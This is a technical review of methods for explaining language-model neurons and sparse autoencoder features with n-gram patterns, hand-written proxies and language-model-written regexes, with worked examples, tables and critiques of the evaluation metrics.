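N2G stores the patterns in a *trie*, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It enters each sequence in reverse, so the pivot comes first and the context follows from right to left. Each complete pattern ends in a node that stores the pivot's activation in the text behind the pattern, divided by the neuron's maximum. The three patterns from the example give this trie, with `*` for the wildcard:

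```
stop
 ├── 't ............ end, 0.70
 ├── never ......... end, 0.45
 └── * ── 't ....... end, 0.60
```

To predict activations on a new text, the program looks up every token among the first nodes of the trie. If it finds the token there, it checks the preceding tokens one by one against the branches below. It outputs the stored activation when it reaches an end node, and 0 if no branch matches. In the sentence "They never stop, but we can't even stop at one stop", every token other than "stop" gets 0 immediately. The three "stop"s get different predictions:

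| Occurrence | Preceding tokens, nearest first | Matching branch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "stop" | never, They | never | 0.45 |
| second "stop" | even, 't | *, 't | 0.60 |
| third "stop" | one, at | none | 0 |

Foote and colleagues count a prediction above 0.5 as a firing, so this trie predicts one firing, on the second "stop". The first "stop" matches a pattern, but its predicted activation does not exceed 0.5. This can happen because pruning may reduce a text's activation by up to half, and a substitution may then halve what is left. A pattern can therefore end up with a quarter of the activation of the text it came from, and if that does not exceed 0.5, the pattern can never produce a predicted firing.

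The trie also produces false positives and false negatives. In "If you can't, stop and rest", the wildcard matches the comma, so the program predicts 0.60 for a "stop" that isn't negated. In "don't you dare stop", the program misses the negated "stop" because two tokens separate it from "'t" and no branch covers that distance.

When several branches match, the main paper uses the highest stored activation, whereas in the workshop version Foote and colleagues used the activation from the longest match. Taking the highest activation means that adding a pattern can raise a prediction but never lower it. Taking the longest match allows for exceptions, because a specific context with a weak activation can override a general one with a strong activation.

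N2G draws the trie as a graph to make it easier for people to read. The graph leaves out the wildcards and merges identical tokens at the same depth, so the trie above would appear as "'t" and "never" pointing to "stop". But the graph doesn't show the distances that the trie requires, and N2G uses only the trie to make predictions.

The graphs work especially well for syntax. Foote and colleagues found neurons for import statements in Go and Python, including one in a later layer that responds to imports of widely used Python packages. Neurons with several unrelated behaviours often have graphs with separate pieces. One graph has three pieces, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top".

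### The test and two lookup tables

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a small transformer with six layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. The transformer uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, making each neuron more likely to respond to a single thing. For every neuron, they randomly split the 20 texts that activated it most, built the trie from ten and tested it on the other ten. Each text was 1,024 tokens long. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation exceeded half its maximum.

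They compared N2G with two lookup tables built from the same ten texts. The *token lookup* stores the highest activation seen on each token and ignores the context. The *n-gram lookup* stores an activation for each exact sequence of a token and the five tokens before it. The table below gives averages over all neurons in the first and last layers.

| Method | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
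| N2G | 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Token lookup | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Five-token context lookup | 0 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| N2G | 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup | 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Five-token context lookup | 5 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Each F1 is the mean of the neurons' individual F1 scores, so it cannot be recomputed from the precision and recall in the same row. The paper describes the scores as computed only on tokens where the neuron fired, but then every precision would be 1, because a false alarm can only occur on a token where the neuron is silent. The workshop version scores firing and silent tokens as two separate classes, so the figures are most likely ordinary precision and recall for firings.

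The token lookup ignores context. In layer 0, it finds 89% of an average neuron's firings, so ten texts are enough to learn most of the tokens on which the neuron fires. But its precision is only 0.45, because the same tokens also occur where the neuron is silent. The n-gram lookup has a precision of 0.97 but misses 87% of firings, because the same six tokens seldom recur in a new text. Its precision is also less reliable than it seems. Precision is undefined for a table that matches nothing in the test texts, and with recall this low there must be many tables with few or no matches, so the average depends on how they are counted.

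N2G sets the amount of context separately for each pattern. In layer 0, this raises precision by 0.22 over the token lookup and lowers recall by only 0.05. In layer 5, it raises precision by 0.18 and lowers recall by 0.13. N2G still has the best F1 there, but its margin over both tables is smaller.

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a token lookup table that stores each token's average activation instead of its maximum. Atkinson and Feucht show the two layer by layer, together with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. The scores fall in deeper layers. GPT-4's explanations had an average correlation of only 0.15 across the model, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). These correlations cannot be compared with N2G's F1 scores because the model, the texts and the measure all differ.

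Comparing neurons with token baselines also helped Bills and colleagues find neurons whose behaviour depends on more than particular tokens, such as neurons that respond to similes.

### Why scores fall with depth

N2G's average F1 falls with each layer, from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.37 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute this to more complex behaviour in later layers. Early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones often respond to more abstract concepts that many different tokens can express. The workshop paper shows a typical graph from layer 0, with a handful of tokens and at most one word of context for each, next to a graph from layer 3 meant to capture software licensing. A list of exact tokens can cover such a topic only by including the relevant tokens one by one.

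Neurons in later layers also needed much more preceding text before they became active. Foote and colleagues tested this on 100 neurons from each layer by removing the preceding tokens and measuring how the activation on the pivot token changed. Individual neurons usually showed distinct jumps at important tokens, and only the averages were smooth.

If a neuron does build up its activation gradually, N2G's importance test can fail. Suppose each of five context tokens adds a fifth of the activation. Padding out any one of them lowers the activation by only 20%, far below the 75% cut-off, so all five become wildcards. The pattern then matches the pivot token in any context, just as a token list would. This would lower precision much more than recall, and between layers 0 and 5, N2G's precision does drop by 43% and its recall by only 19%. The drop in precision may also have other causes. For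 instance, if later neurons fire on fewer tokens in their top texts, the same rate of false alarms gives a lower precision.

Contrary to the trend, the n-gram lookup's recall doubles from 0.13 to 0.26, and its F1 in layer 5 is slightly higher than the token lookup's. Foote and colleagues suggest that later neurons need longer and more specific contexts, which suits a table with five tokens of context. But the table only works if those contexts recur word for word. Some later neurons therefore probably respond to long fixed phrases, such as standard legal text, while others respond to topics that no fixed phrase covers, and a layer's average includes both kinds.

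Work with other methods and models has also found that scores generally get worse in later layers. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method, Summarize and Score, which collects the n-grams that most activate a unit and has a language model summarise them. Its developers found this decline when they applied it to the language model BERT. They used units found by a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, so the decline is not specific to neurons.

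Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that 91% of the single-word features in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small are in layer 0. They counted a feature only if its strongest activations clearly favoured one complete word and its variants. These features, the simplest kind, were a small minority of all features even in GPT-2 small.

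Later layers still contain a great deal of information about nearby tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) fed single tokens without context to GPT-2 small and found that 76% of the features in layer 8 responded to at least one of them. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in such autoencoders mainly serve to reconstruct common single tokens. They also found that the last three tokens of a text are generally enough to approximate the model's internal vector at any depth. This is compatible with Foote and colleagues' finding that neurons in later layers need long contexts, because particular neurons can depend on earlier tokens even when the last few tokens mostly determine the vector they read from.

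Even some early neurons don't follow a simple rule. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. A short token pattern would describe these neurons poorly.

### What the top texts hide

The texts used to build the trie and those used to test it all come from the 20 texts in the training set that activate the neuron most strongly, so the test can't reveal behaviour that occurs only outside those 20. If a neuron responds strongly to a Dutch phrase and more weakly to a Swedish one, its top 20 texts may contain only Dutch. The trie then has no Swedish pattern, and the test has no Swedish text to show that one is missing. Foote and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons with a consistent pattern in one collection of texts and a different pattern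 in another.

The firing threshold also removes weak activations. Foote and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that they studied only the text that most activates each neuron.

The random split also doesn't guarantee that the test texts differ much from the texts used to build the rule. Some exact six-token sequences occurred in both halves, and the n-gram lookup could not have scored without them. For neurons that respond to standard phrases, the test therefore partly measures whether the rule can recognise text it has already seen.

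The rate of false alarms on ordinary text is also unknown. For 50 random neurons per layer, the workshop paper reports a recall of 0.99 to 1.0 on silent tokens. A recall of 0.99 means about ten false alarms in a text of 1,024 tokens. The rate may well be lower on ordinary text, which has less in common with the texts the patterns were extracted from, but real firings are also rarer there.

The choice of model probably helped N2G too. Foote and colleagues picked a SoLU model because its neurons are easier to interpret, and they expect the graphs to be less complete for ordinary transformers. Bills and colleagues likewise found that changing a model's activation function could improve the scores of GPT-4's explanations. Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores of these explanations also fell sharply as the model under study grew. N2G's six-layer model is much smaller than GPT-2 XL, which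 has 48 layers, so N2G's scores on neurons are closer to a favourable case than to a typical one.

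## How well do n-gram patterns predict sparse autoencoder features?

N-gram patterns predict some sparse autoencoder features well and others hardly at all, and the results depend a good deal on the autoencoder. Most of the evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran a modified N2G on autoencoders they had trained on GPT-2 small. These autoencoders take the model's vectors at layer 8 as input. This layer is three quarters of the way through the model, where it should represent many features without yet specialising in predicting the next token. Every text was 64 tokens long, which probably favours n-gram patterns because no feature can depend on anything more than 63 tokens back.

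### Building rules from random firings

Foote and colleagues built and tested their patterns on the texts that activated a neuron most strongly. Gao and colleagues instead drew up to 16 firings of each feature at random, counting any activation above zero as a firing. For each one, the modified program does the following:

1. It finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the firing token, on which the feature keeps at least half of its original activation.
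2. It replaces each position in this stretch with a padding token and inserts a wildcard wherever the feature doesn't need the original token.
3. It inserts a padding token at the beginning of the text, which moves all the other tokens one place along. If this matters to the feature, the pattern has to depend on absolute position.

The position check is an addition to N2G, and it matters for some features of GPT-2 small. One feature, found repeatedly across autoencoders, typically has an activation between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and much smaller activations elsewhere. If a text begins with "The", a program without the check would predict that the feature fires on "The" anywhere in a text. Gao and colleagues describe no counterpart to N2G's DistilBERT step, so their rules seem to contain only tokens from the sampled firings.

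The test is harder when activations are sampled at random instead of taken from the strongest. Another recurring feature is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are mostly in highly repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess notation, but randomly sampled ones look unrelated to one another. A rule for repetitive text could predict the strongest activations well and still miss most of the others.

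Gao and colleagues measured recall on up to 16 further random firings. Their printed examples suggest that they measured precision on a sample of texts in which the pattern matches, which would keep false alarms at their natural rate.

### Two features, and why 16 examples may be too few

Gao and colleagues show one feature that N2G captures well and one that it doesn't. The first fires in texts containing words such as "pranks" and "Puns" or the username "mepwn12". The N2G patterns for this feature match strings such as "Prankster" and "NoPwn1ntended". They have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, which gives an F1 of 0.71.

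The second feature fires in texts full of digits, including dates like "04Jul65", chat timestamps and serial numbers. Its patterns, one of which matches "0001" in a web address, have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Exact tokens describe such a feature poorly, because the same digits appear in many contexts and a new timestamp will usually contain different ones. One hit in 16 firings would give a recall of 0.06, so the count must include more than 16 firings, perhaps because some of the sampled texts contain several.

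A low recall can also result from the small number of examples. Suppose a feature fires on $M$ different n-grams, all equally common, and the program learns an n-gram perfectly as soon as it sees it once. After 16 random firings, the expected recall is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{16}.$$

The table compares this with the recall after 160 firings.

| Different n-grams ($M$) | Expected recall, 16 firings | Expected recall, 160 firings |
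|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A feature with 20 equally common n-grams would therefore have a recall of 0.56, the same as the first feature, even though a complete list of n-grams would describe it perfectly. Real n-grams are not equally common, so the table is only a rough guide.

Many features respond to a wide range of tokens. Gao and colleagues estimated an effective number of tokens for each feature, which equals $m$ if the feature responds equally to $m$ tokens. About a quarter of the features formed a cluster in which this number was always below 100. For the rest, it could reach 1,000. Sixteen firings contain at most 16 different final tokens, so N2G cannot cover the broadest features.

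### Larger and sparser autoencoders are easier

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders that varied in the total number of features ($n$) and the number active on each token ($k$). N2G generally worked better with a larger $n$ and a smaller $k$. An exception was the autoencoder with $n = 2{,}048$ and $k = 512$, which scored well because many of its features fire so often that almost any rule is right much of the time.

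The average base rate of an autoencoder's features is $k/n$. A rule that fires on every token has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's base rate. The next table shows the rule's F1 on a feature with the average base rate, for four of the settings that Gao and colleagues mention.

| Features in total | Active per token | Average base rate | F1 of a rule that always fires |
|---|---|---|---|
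| 2,048 | 512 | 25% | 0.40 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.10% | 0.002 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.02% | 0.0005 |

Base rates can't explain the general trend, though, because features fire less often as $n$ grows and $k$ shrinks, which makes high precision harder to reach. Scores rise anyway, so the patterns must fit the features better. A likely reason is that features in larger autoencoders are narrower, so 16 firings cover more of what each feature does.

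Two later papers also found that features are more specific in larger autoencoders. Dooms and Wilhelm fed single tokens to GPT-2 small and counted how many strongly activated each feature (above 5) in autoencoders of several sizes. Fewer tokens did so in the larger autoencoders, and the features of the largest tended to represent specific tokens. Cho and colleagues found that wider autoencoders have a larger share of features devoted to a single word.

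An autoencoder whose features are easier to describe with n-grams can do worse on other measures. Gao and colleagues also measured how well single features predict the labels in 61 classification datasets, and how few of the model's output tokens are affected when they delete a feature. Raising $k$ worsened the N2G scores but improved both other measures, until $k$ came close to the 768 dimensions of the model's vectors. With 32,768 features and 32 active, earlier layers had better N2G scores, as Foote and colleagues had found for neurons, but later layers did better on the other two measures.

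### Why TopK helps

The autoencoder's activation function also affects how well n-gram patterns predict its features. Gao and colleagues compared their TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, with standard ReLU autoencoders with the same number of features and about the same number active per token. Under N2G, the TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision. For example, if a ReLU autoencoder had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.40, these ratios would give a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.60, raising F1 from 0.48 to 0.57.

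The features of both kinds fire equally often on average, so base rates don't explain the difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious firings. A ReLU autoencoder can leave a feature faintly active on tokens that have little to do with it, whereas TopK sets small activations to zero. When the sample is random and the threshold is zero, spurious firings lower recall because some of the 16 examples contain patterns that will never recur and some of the test firings follow no pattern. A higher threshold would ignore the faintest firings, so it would probably narrow the gap.

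### Running the model on simulated features

Precision and recall don't account for how strongly a feature fires, and averaging them over features gives every feature equal weight. Gao and colleagues therefore added a test that takes more compute, which replaces the real features with simulated ones inside GPT-2 small. At every token, N2G supplies a value for each feature, the decoder turns these values into a vector, and this vector replaces the model's own at layer 8. The remaining layers then run as usual. The test measures the model's error in predicting the next token, called the loss, which should stay low if the patterns are good.

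N2G's values need rescaling first. Let $a$ be a feature's real activation and $s$ the simulated one. The best scale factor $c$ minimises the average squared error

$$E[(a - cs)^2] = E[a^2] - 2c\,E[sa] + c^2 E[s^2].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$-2E[sa] + 2c\,E[s^2] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares regression of $a$ on $s$ without a constant term. Gao and colleagues estimate it on a separate set of training tokens. They write that the scaling serves to "minimize variance explained", which must be a slip for unexplained variance, since the simulation should explain as much variance as possible.

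The formula also shows how the test weighs errors. Take a yes/no pattern with precision $P$ and recall $r$, for a feature with base rate $\pi$, and let $m$ be the mean activation on the firings that the pattern finds. Then $E[sa] = \pi r m$, and $E[s^2]$ is simply the share of tokens that the pattern matches, $\pi r/P$. This gives

$$c = P\,m, \qquad \text{reduction in squared error} = \frac{E[sa]^2}{E[s^2]} = \pi\,m^2\,P\,r.$$

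The reduction in squared error is relative to predicting zero everywhere. It depends on the product of precision and recall, so it is small if either is very low, even when the other is high. If all firings were equally strong, the patterns for the "pranks" feature would remove 54% of its squared error and those for the digits feature 0.3%. An unreliable pattern also adds little error, because its scale factor is small.

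The factor $\pi m^2$ gives more weight to features that fire often or strongly. A missed firing pattern matters more to the model if it affects one token in a hundred than if it affects one in ten thousand, and Gao and colleagues cite this as an advantage of the test. The test also handles very dense features better than F1 does. A rule that always fires can have an excellent F1 on such a feature, even though it supplies the same value at every token and loses all the variation that later layers might use. The formula is only an approximate guide to the result, because the loss is not a sum of squared errors and mistakes in different features can add up or cancel out.

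Gao and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's loss on simulated features with that of a bigram baseline, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. With the best autoencoders, GPT-2 small did better than the baseline. Larger and sparser autoencoders gave a lower loss, in line with the precision and recall results. But the model did much better on the autoencoders' real activations, so the patterns did not explain most of what the autoencoders capture.

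This baseline is more demanding than the usual one, which replaces the vector with zeros. Zeros damage the model's performance so badly that nearly any substitute scores well by comparison. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by that measure, even though GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's output performed only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

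Beating the bigram baseline is weak evidence that the patterns capture context. If every pattern were a plain token list, the simulated vector at each position would depend only on the token there, but the remaining layers could still use attention to combine vectors from several positions. The model could therefore, in principle, beat the baseline without any pattern looking beyond a single token. Running the same test with token lists would show how much the longer patterns add.

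Some of the unexplained part probably follows rules that N2G can't express. Gao and colleagues thought that most features in their GPT-2 small autoencoders were interpretable even on random firings. One feature fires on text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and another fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeated sequence. Neither can be described by a short n-gram. Because N2G captures only very simple patterns, Gao and colleagues hoped for more expressive explanations that would still take little enough compute to test for precision.

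### Other n-gram tests on sparse autoencoders

Dooms and Wilhelm instead fed n-grams to the model and recorded which features responded. They used a publicly available ReLU autoencoder for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Besides single tokens, they tried the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. Most features responded to at least one of these inputs, and the minority that responded to none seemed to depend more on meaning.

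They also tried to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Among the 76% of features that respond to at least one single token, the prediction included the strongest token for 39% (about 30% of all features) and at least one activating token for 66% (about 50% of all features). These figures are not comparable with N2G's recall, because the n-grams appeared on their own. A feature may respond to "stop" in isolation but not to most occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text.

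The autoencoder that Dooms and Wilhelm tested belongs to a set that covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 294,912 features in total. Cho and colleagues applied a much stricter criterion to the whole set. They looked at each feature's 20 strongest activations and computed two numbers. The gap is the relative drop from the strongest activation to the second strongest, and the purity is the share of the 20 that fall on the same word. The count varies enormously with the cut-offs:

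| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only? | Features | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.05% |

The paper itself gives shares from 29.2% down to 0.60% because it divides the count for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. Even the lowest cut-offs probably miss many features that a token list would predict well. For example, a feature that fires equally strongly on every "stop" has a gap of zero, so it fails the test even though the one-word list "stop" describes it exactly.

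How many features an n-gram can describe also depends on what the autoencoder has to learn. An ordinary autoencoder has to rebuild the whole vector at each token, including the part that encodes the token itself, and it uses up features on this. Dooms and Wilhelm gave theirs a lookup table that adds a learned vector for the current token to the decoder's output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

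Here $t$ is the current token and $b$ is a constant offset. The encoder stays the same, but the features no longer need to represent common tokens. In these autoencoders, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token. A small blind test rated the complexity of features from 1 (responds to single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and the average for TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table. The autoencoders also needed about 25% fewer active features to reconstruct the vectors equally well. N2G would probably score much worse on these autoencoders, even though they describe the same layer of the same model more efficiently.

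## Can a person or a language model write the pattern directly?

A person or a language model can write the pattern directly, and a written rule can cover text that appears in none of the examples. N2G can't do this, which is why it did so poorly on the digits feature in Gao and colleagues' autoencoder, where a person would start from `\d`, which matches any digit. But the writer must first work out what the feature responds to. This is easy for a few features, and hand-written rules do fairly well on them. Language models can write regexes for thousands of features at once, but the largest trial so far tested something easier than predicting where a single feature fires.

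### Rules for four features

Bricken and colleagues wrote rules for four features of a one-layer transformer. Their autoencoder splits the activity of the layer's 512 neurons into 4,096 features. The four features with rules respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, which encodes arbitrary data in 64 characters (letters, digits, "+" and "/").

Each rule, which they call a proxy, measures how much more likely a stretch of text $s$ is in the given context than in text generally:

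$$\text{proxy}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}.$$

A value above zero means the text fits the context better than average. For each token, the rule takes the highest value among stretches of different lengths that end at that token, so it never uses later text. It estimates $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$.

For base64, they treat the text as a random string in which each of the 64 characters has a probability of 1/64 and any other character has a probability of $10^{-10}$. Suppose the token "Qg" makes up one token in ten million. Its probability in base64 is 1/64², or 1 in 4,096, so the ratio is about 2,400 and the proxy is positive. The token "the", without a space in front, also consists of base64 characters, and its probability in base64 is 1 in 262,144. But if it makes up one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, the ratio is only 0.04 and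 the proxy is negative. The regex `[A-Za-z0-9+/]+` could not distinguish these tokens because it matches both, along with almost every English word. The DNA proxy works the same way with four letters. It always uses two or more tokens together, because a single token such as "CAT" may be an ordinary word.

The proxies for scripts are simpler. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is 1 if every character of $s$ belongs to the Unicode ranges for Arabic script and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the ratio is either about 770 or practically zero. A regex that lists the Unicode ranges would give the same yes/no answer, except for tokens that hold only part of a character.

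The table shows how well each proxy correlates with its feature. For comparison, the last column gives each feature's correlation with the most similar feature from a second transformer, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same data from a different random starting point.

| Feature | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
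| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The Arabic correlation was measured over 40 million tokens, with the feature firing at its natural rate, so it doesn't have the problems of balanced or top-and-random samples. Bricken and colleagues also report that 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires are in Arabic script. They call this the feature's specificity because they treat the feature as a detector of the script. If the rule is used to predict the feature, the same number is the rule's recall.

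They don't give the rule's precision, but the correlation sets a lower limit on it. Let $s$ be 1 where the rule matches and 0 elsewhere, $a$ the activation, and $f$ 1 where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere. For a rare feature the averages of $s$ and $a$ are close to zero, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{E[sa]^2}{E[s^2]\,E[a^2]} \le \frac{E[sf]}{E[s]} = \text{precision}.$$

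The Arabic rule therefore has a precision of at least about 0.55 and, with a recall of 0.81, an F1 of at least about 0.65. Bricken and colleagues also reduced the DNA proxy to a yes or no, and its precision is at least 0.64. These are good results for rules that nobody fitted to the features' activations.

### Where the rules and the features disagree

In all four cases, the second model's feature predicts the first feature better than the hand-written rule does. The gap is largest for base64 and Hebrew. Random noise in the first feature would lower both correlations, so much of what the rules miss must be regular behaviour that both models learned.

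For DNA, the rule is too narrow. Bricken and colleagues checked random examples where the rule and the feature disagree, and in all but two the feature had correctly fired on DNA. The rule fails on "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fires on the `'-` in `5'-TCT`, a conventional way to begin a sequence, but the rule doesn't count punctuation as DNA. A person could fix both errors by allowing spaces and adding the prefix. The feature also may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, and that disagreement is harder to fix.

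For Arabic, the rule is too broad, because several features each cover part of the script. The main feature didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature did. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. Hebrew has a similar pair of features. The Hebrew feature also fires on spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, but the rule counts those characters as non-Hebrew.

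The base64 rule is also too broad. It accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have their own feature. Base64 has three features in this autoencoder, though only one in a smaller autoencoder with 512 features. The feature in the table fires more on letters, while another fires more on single digits. This distinction makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't have another digit after it. A rule for the single-digit feature has to refer to tokens, since the characters alone don't show where one token ends and the next begins.

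The third base64 feature seemed to follow no rule at first. Bricken and colleagues then noticed that it responds to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces, and concluded that it fires on base64 strings that encode plain ASCII text. Someone who knows this can write a regex for the feature, which is easier than finding out what the feature does. Base64 turns three bytes into four characters, and every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so the first character in each group of four is always a letter from A to Z or a to f. The second and third characters are similarly restricted, while the fourth can be any of the 64.

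Rules also fit strong activations better than weak ones. Only 25% of tokens are in Arabic script when the Arabic feature is barely active, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Counting only activations above 5 as firings would therefore raise the same rule's recall from 0.81 to 0.98.

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features for being easy to analyse. They expect that a simple proxy would be hard to define for most features, such as one for text about fantasy games. The four correlations are therefore closer to the best that quick hand-written rules can achieve than to what such rules would achieve on a typical feature.

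### Trying a library of rules on every neuron

Writing a separate rule for each unit takes a lot of time. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), who worked with neurons rather than features, instead wrote several hundred tests and ran all of them on every neuron they studied. Each test labels every token with a yes or no. Some tests check the token itself, such as whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. Others use the parts of speech and grammatical roles marked by spaCy, a software package.

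The score of a test is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

In this formula, $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The score equals the explained variance of a simulator that predicts one average for tokens with the label and another for tokens without it. For a yes/no label, the score is also the square of the Pearson correlation. On this scale, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic rule would score 0.55 and their DNA rule 0.64.

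Gurnee and colleagues applied the tests to neurons that have a close counterpart in other models. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one version met their criterion. They sorted many of these into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they mostly occur (24 layers in total) |
|---|---|---|
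| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word | first two layers |
| Alphabet | a single letter, and more weakly tokens that start with it | a subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma | layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout |
| Semantic | topics and contexts, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts | not stated |

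A token list describes the unigram neurons, which were the most common, but the list has to be precise. A common word like "on" has up to four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether it has a space in front. Some neurons also respond differently to "an" as a word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "Gigantism". A regex can express this with `\b`, which marks the edge of a word.

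One observation can extend the whole library. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to any token that follows a comma. They reran the unigram tests with all labels shifted by one token and found many more previous-token neurons. The comma pattern can be written as the n-gram ", *", where * is a wildcard.

A library of tests covers only the patterns that someone thought to include. With several hundred labels, the best one may only be related to the correct one, so a high rank doesn't prove that a label is right. Semantic neurons were the hardest to handle. For these, Gurnee and colleagues used the source of each text and hand-labelled topics in place of a rule, and they acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

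### Regexes written by a language model

A language model can propose a rule for every unit and revise it when it scores badly. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write regexes based on sparse autoencoder features. Their system, RegexRoute, decides which of several language models should answer a user's query. Such routers usually run a neural network on each query, and Lu and colleagues wanted to replace it with regexes that run on an ordinary processor.

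They took an autoencoder with 16,384 features for the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 20,000 documents of web text, mathematics, code and dialogue, each cut to at most 512 tokens. The procedure is as follows:

1. They add up each feature's activations in each document and compute how strongly every pair of features correlates across documents, ignoring the sign. A clustering algorithm then sorts the features into 128 families.
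2. Claude Opus 5 reads short descriptions of a family's features from Neuronpedia, along with tokens associated with the family. It proposes three regexes, each with a counting rule, such as the number of matches or the number of matches per word.
3. A program runs each regex on 13,394 documents. It also counts how often the family's features fire in each document, with any activation above zero as a firing. The score is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings of the documents.
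4. Claude sees the scores and proposes three more regexes. The program keeps the best of the six and freezes it.

One of the resulting rules simply counts the matches of `\d`. In "Add 17 and 8." the matches are 1, 7 and 8, so the rule's value is 3.

Lu and colleagues then measured the agreement on 6,641 documents that they had not used in the procedure. They compared the full method with two reduced versions, each of which also had six attempts per regex:

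| What Claude received | Tau-b, 32 families | Tau-b, 128 families |
|---|---|---|
| nothing from the autoencoder | 0.234 | 0.285 |
| descriptions and tokens | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| descriptions, tokens and scores | 0.447 | 0.471 |

If ties are rare, a tau-b of 0.471 means that the regex puts about 74% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A tau-b of 0.285 means it gets about 64% right.

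The last step in the table, from 0.387 to 0.471, isolates the effect of letting Claude revise its proposals, because both versions had the same information and the program chose the best of six by score in each. The rise from 0.285 to 0.387 has two possible causes. In the lower-scoring version, Claude had no autoencoder information and also had to choose its favourite regex without seeing any scores.

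The 0.285 is surprisingly high for regexes that Claude wrote without knowing anything about the families. It is this high partly because Lu and colleagues afterwards paired regexes with families to maximize average agreement on the first set of documents, as they did for all three versions. But pairing can only help if general properties of a text, such as how much code it contains, already predict much of what the features do.

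### Why ranking documents is easier than predicting tokens

RegexRoute's score compares totals per document, so a regex can score well without matching the tokens on which the features fire. Suppose a family fires only on equals signs, and documents with more equals signs always have more digits. The regex `\d` would then get a perfect tau-b of 1, but it would match none of the tokens on which the family fires, so its precision and recall as a simulator would both be zero.

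Document length also matters, because a longer text usually contains more firings and more matches of almost any regex. Two counts can therefore agree even if they have nothing else in common. The final regexes suggest that this effect was substantial. The instructions told Claude to prefer matches per word, which corrects for length, whenever the scores were nearly equal, yet 124 of the 128 regexes use plain counts. At least eight of them count every word in the document and add an extra match for certain words. One of these, `propn_weighted_len`, gives the extra match to words capitalised mid-sentence. Claude apparently found that length was a good predictor and built it into the rules. The tau-b of document length alone would be a useful baseline.

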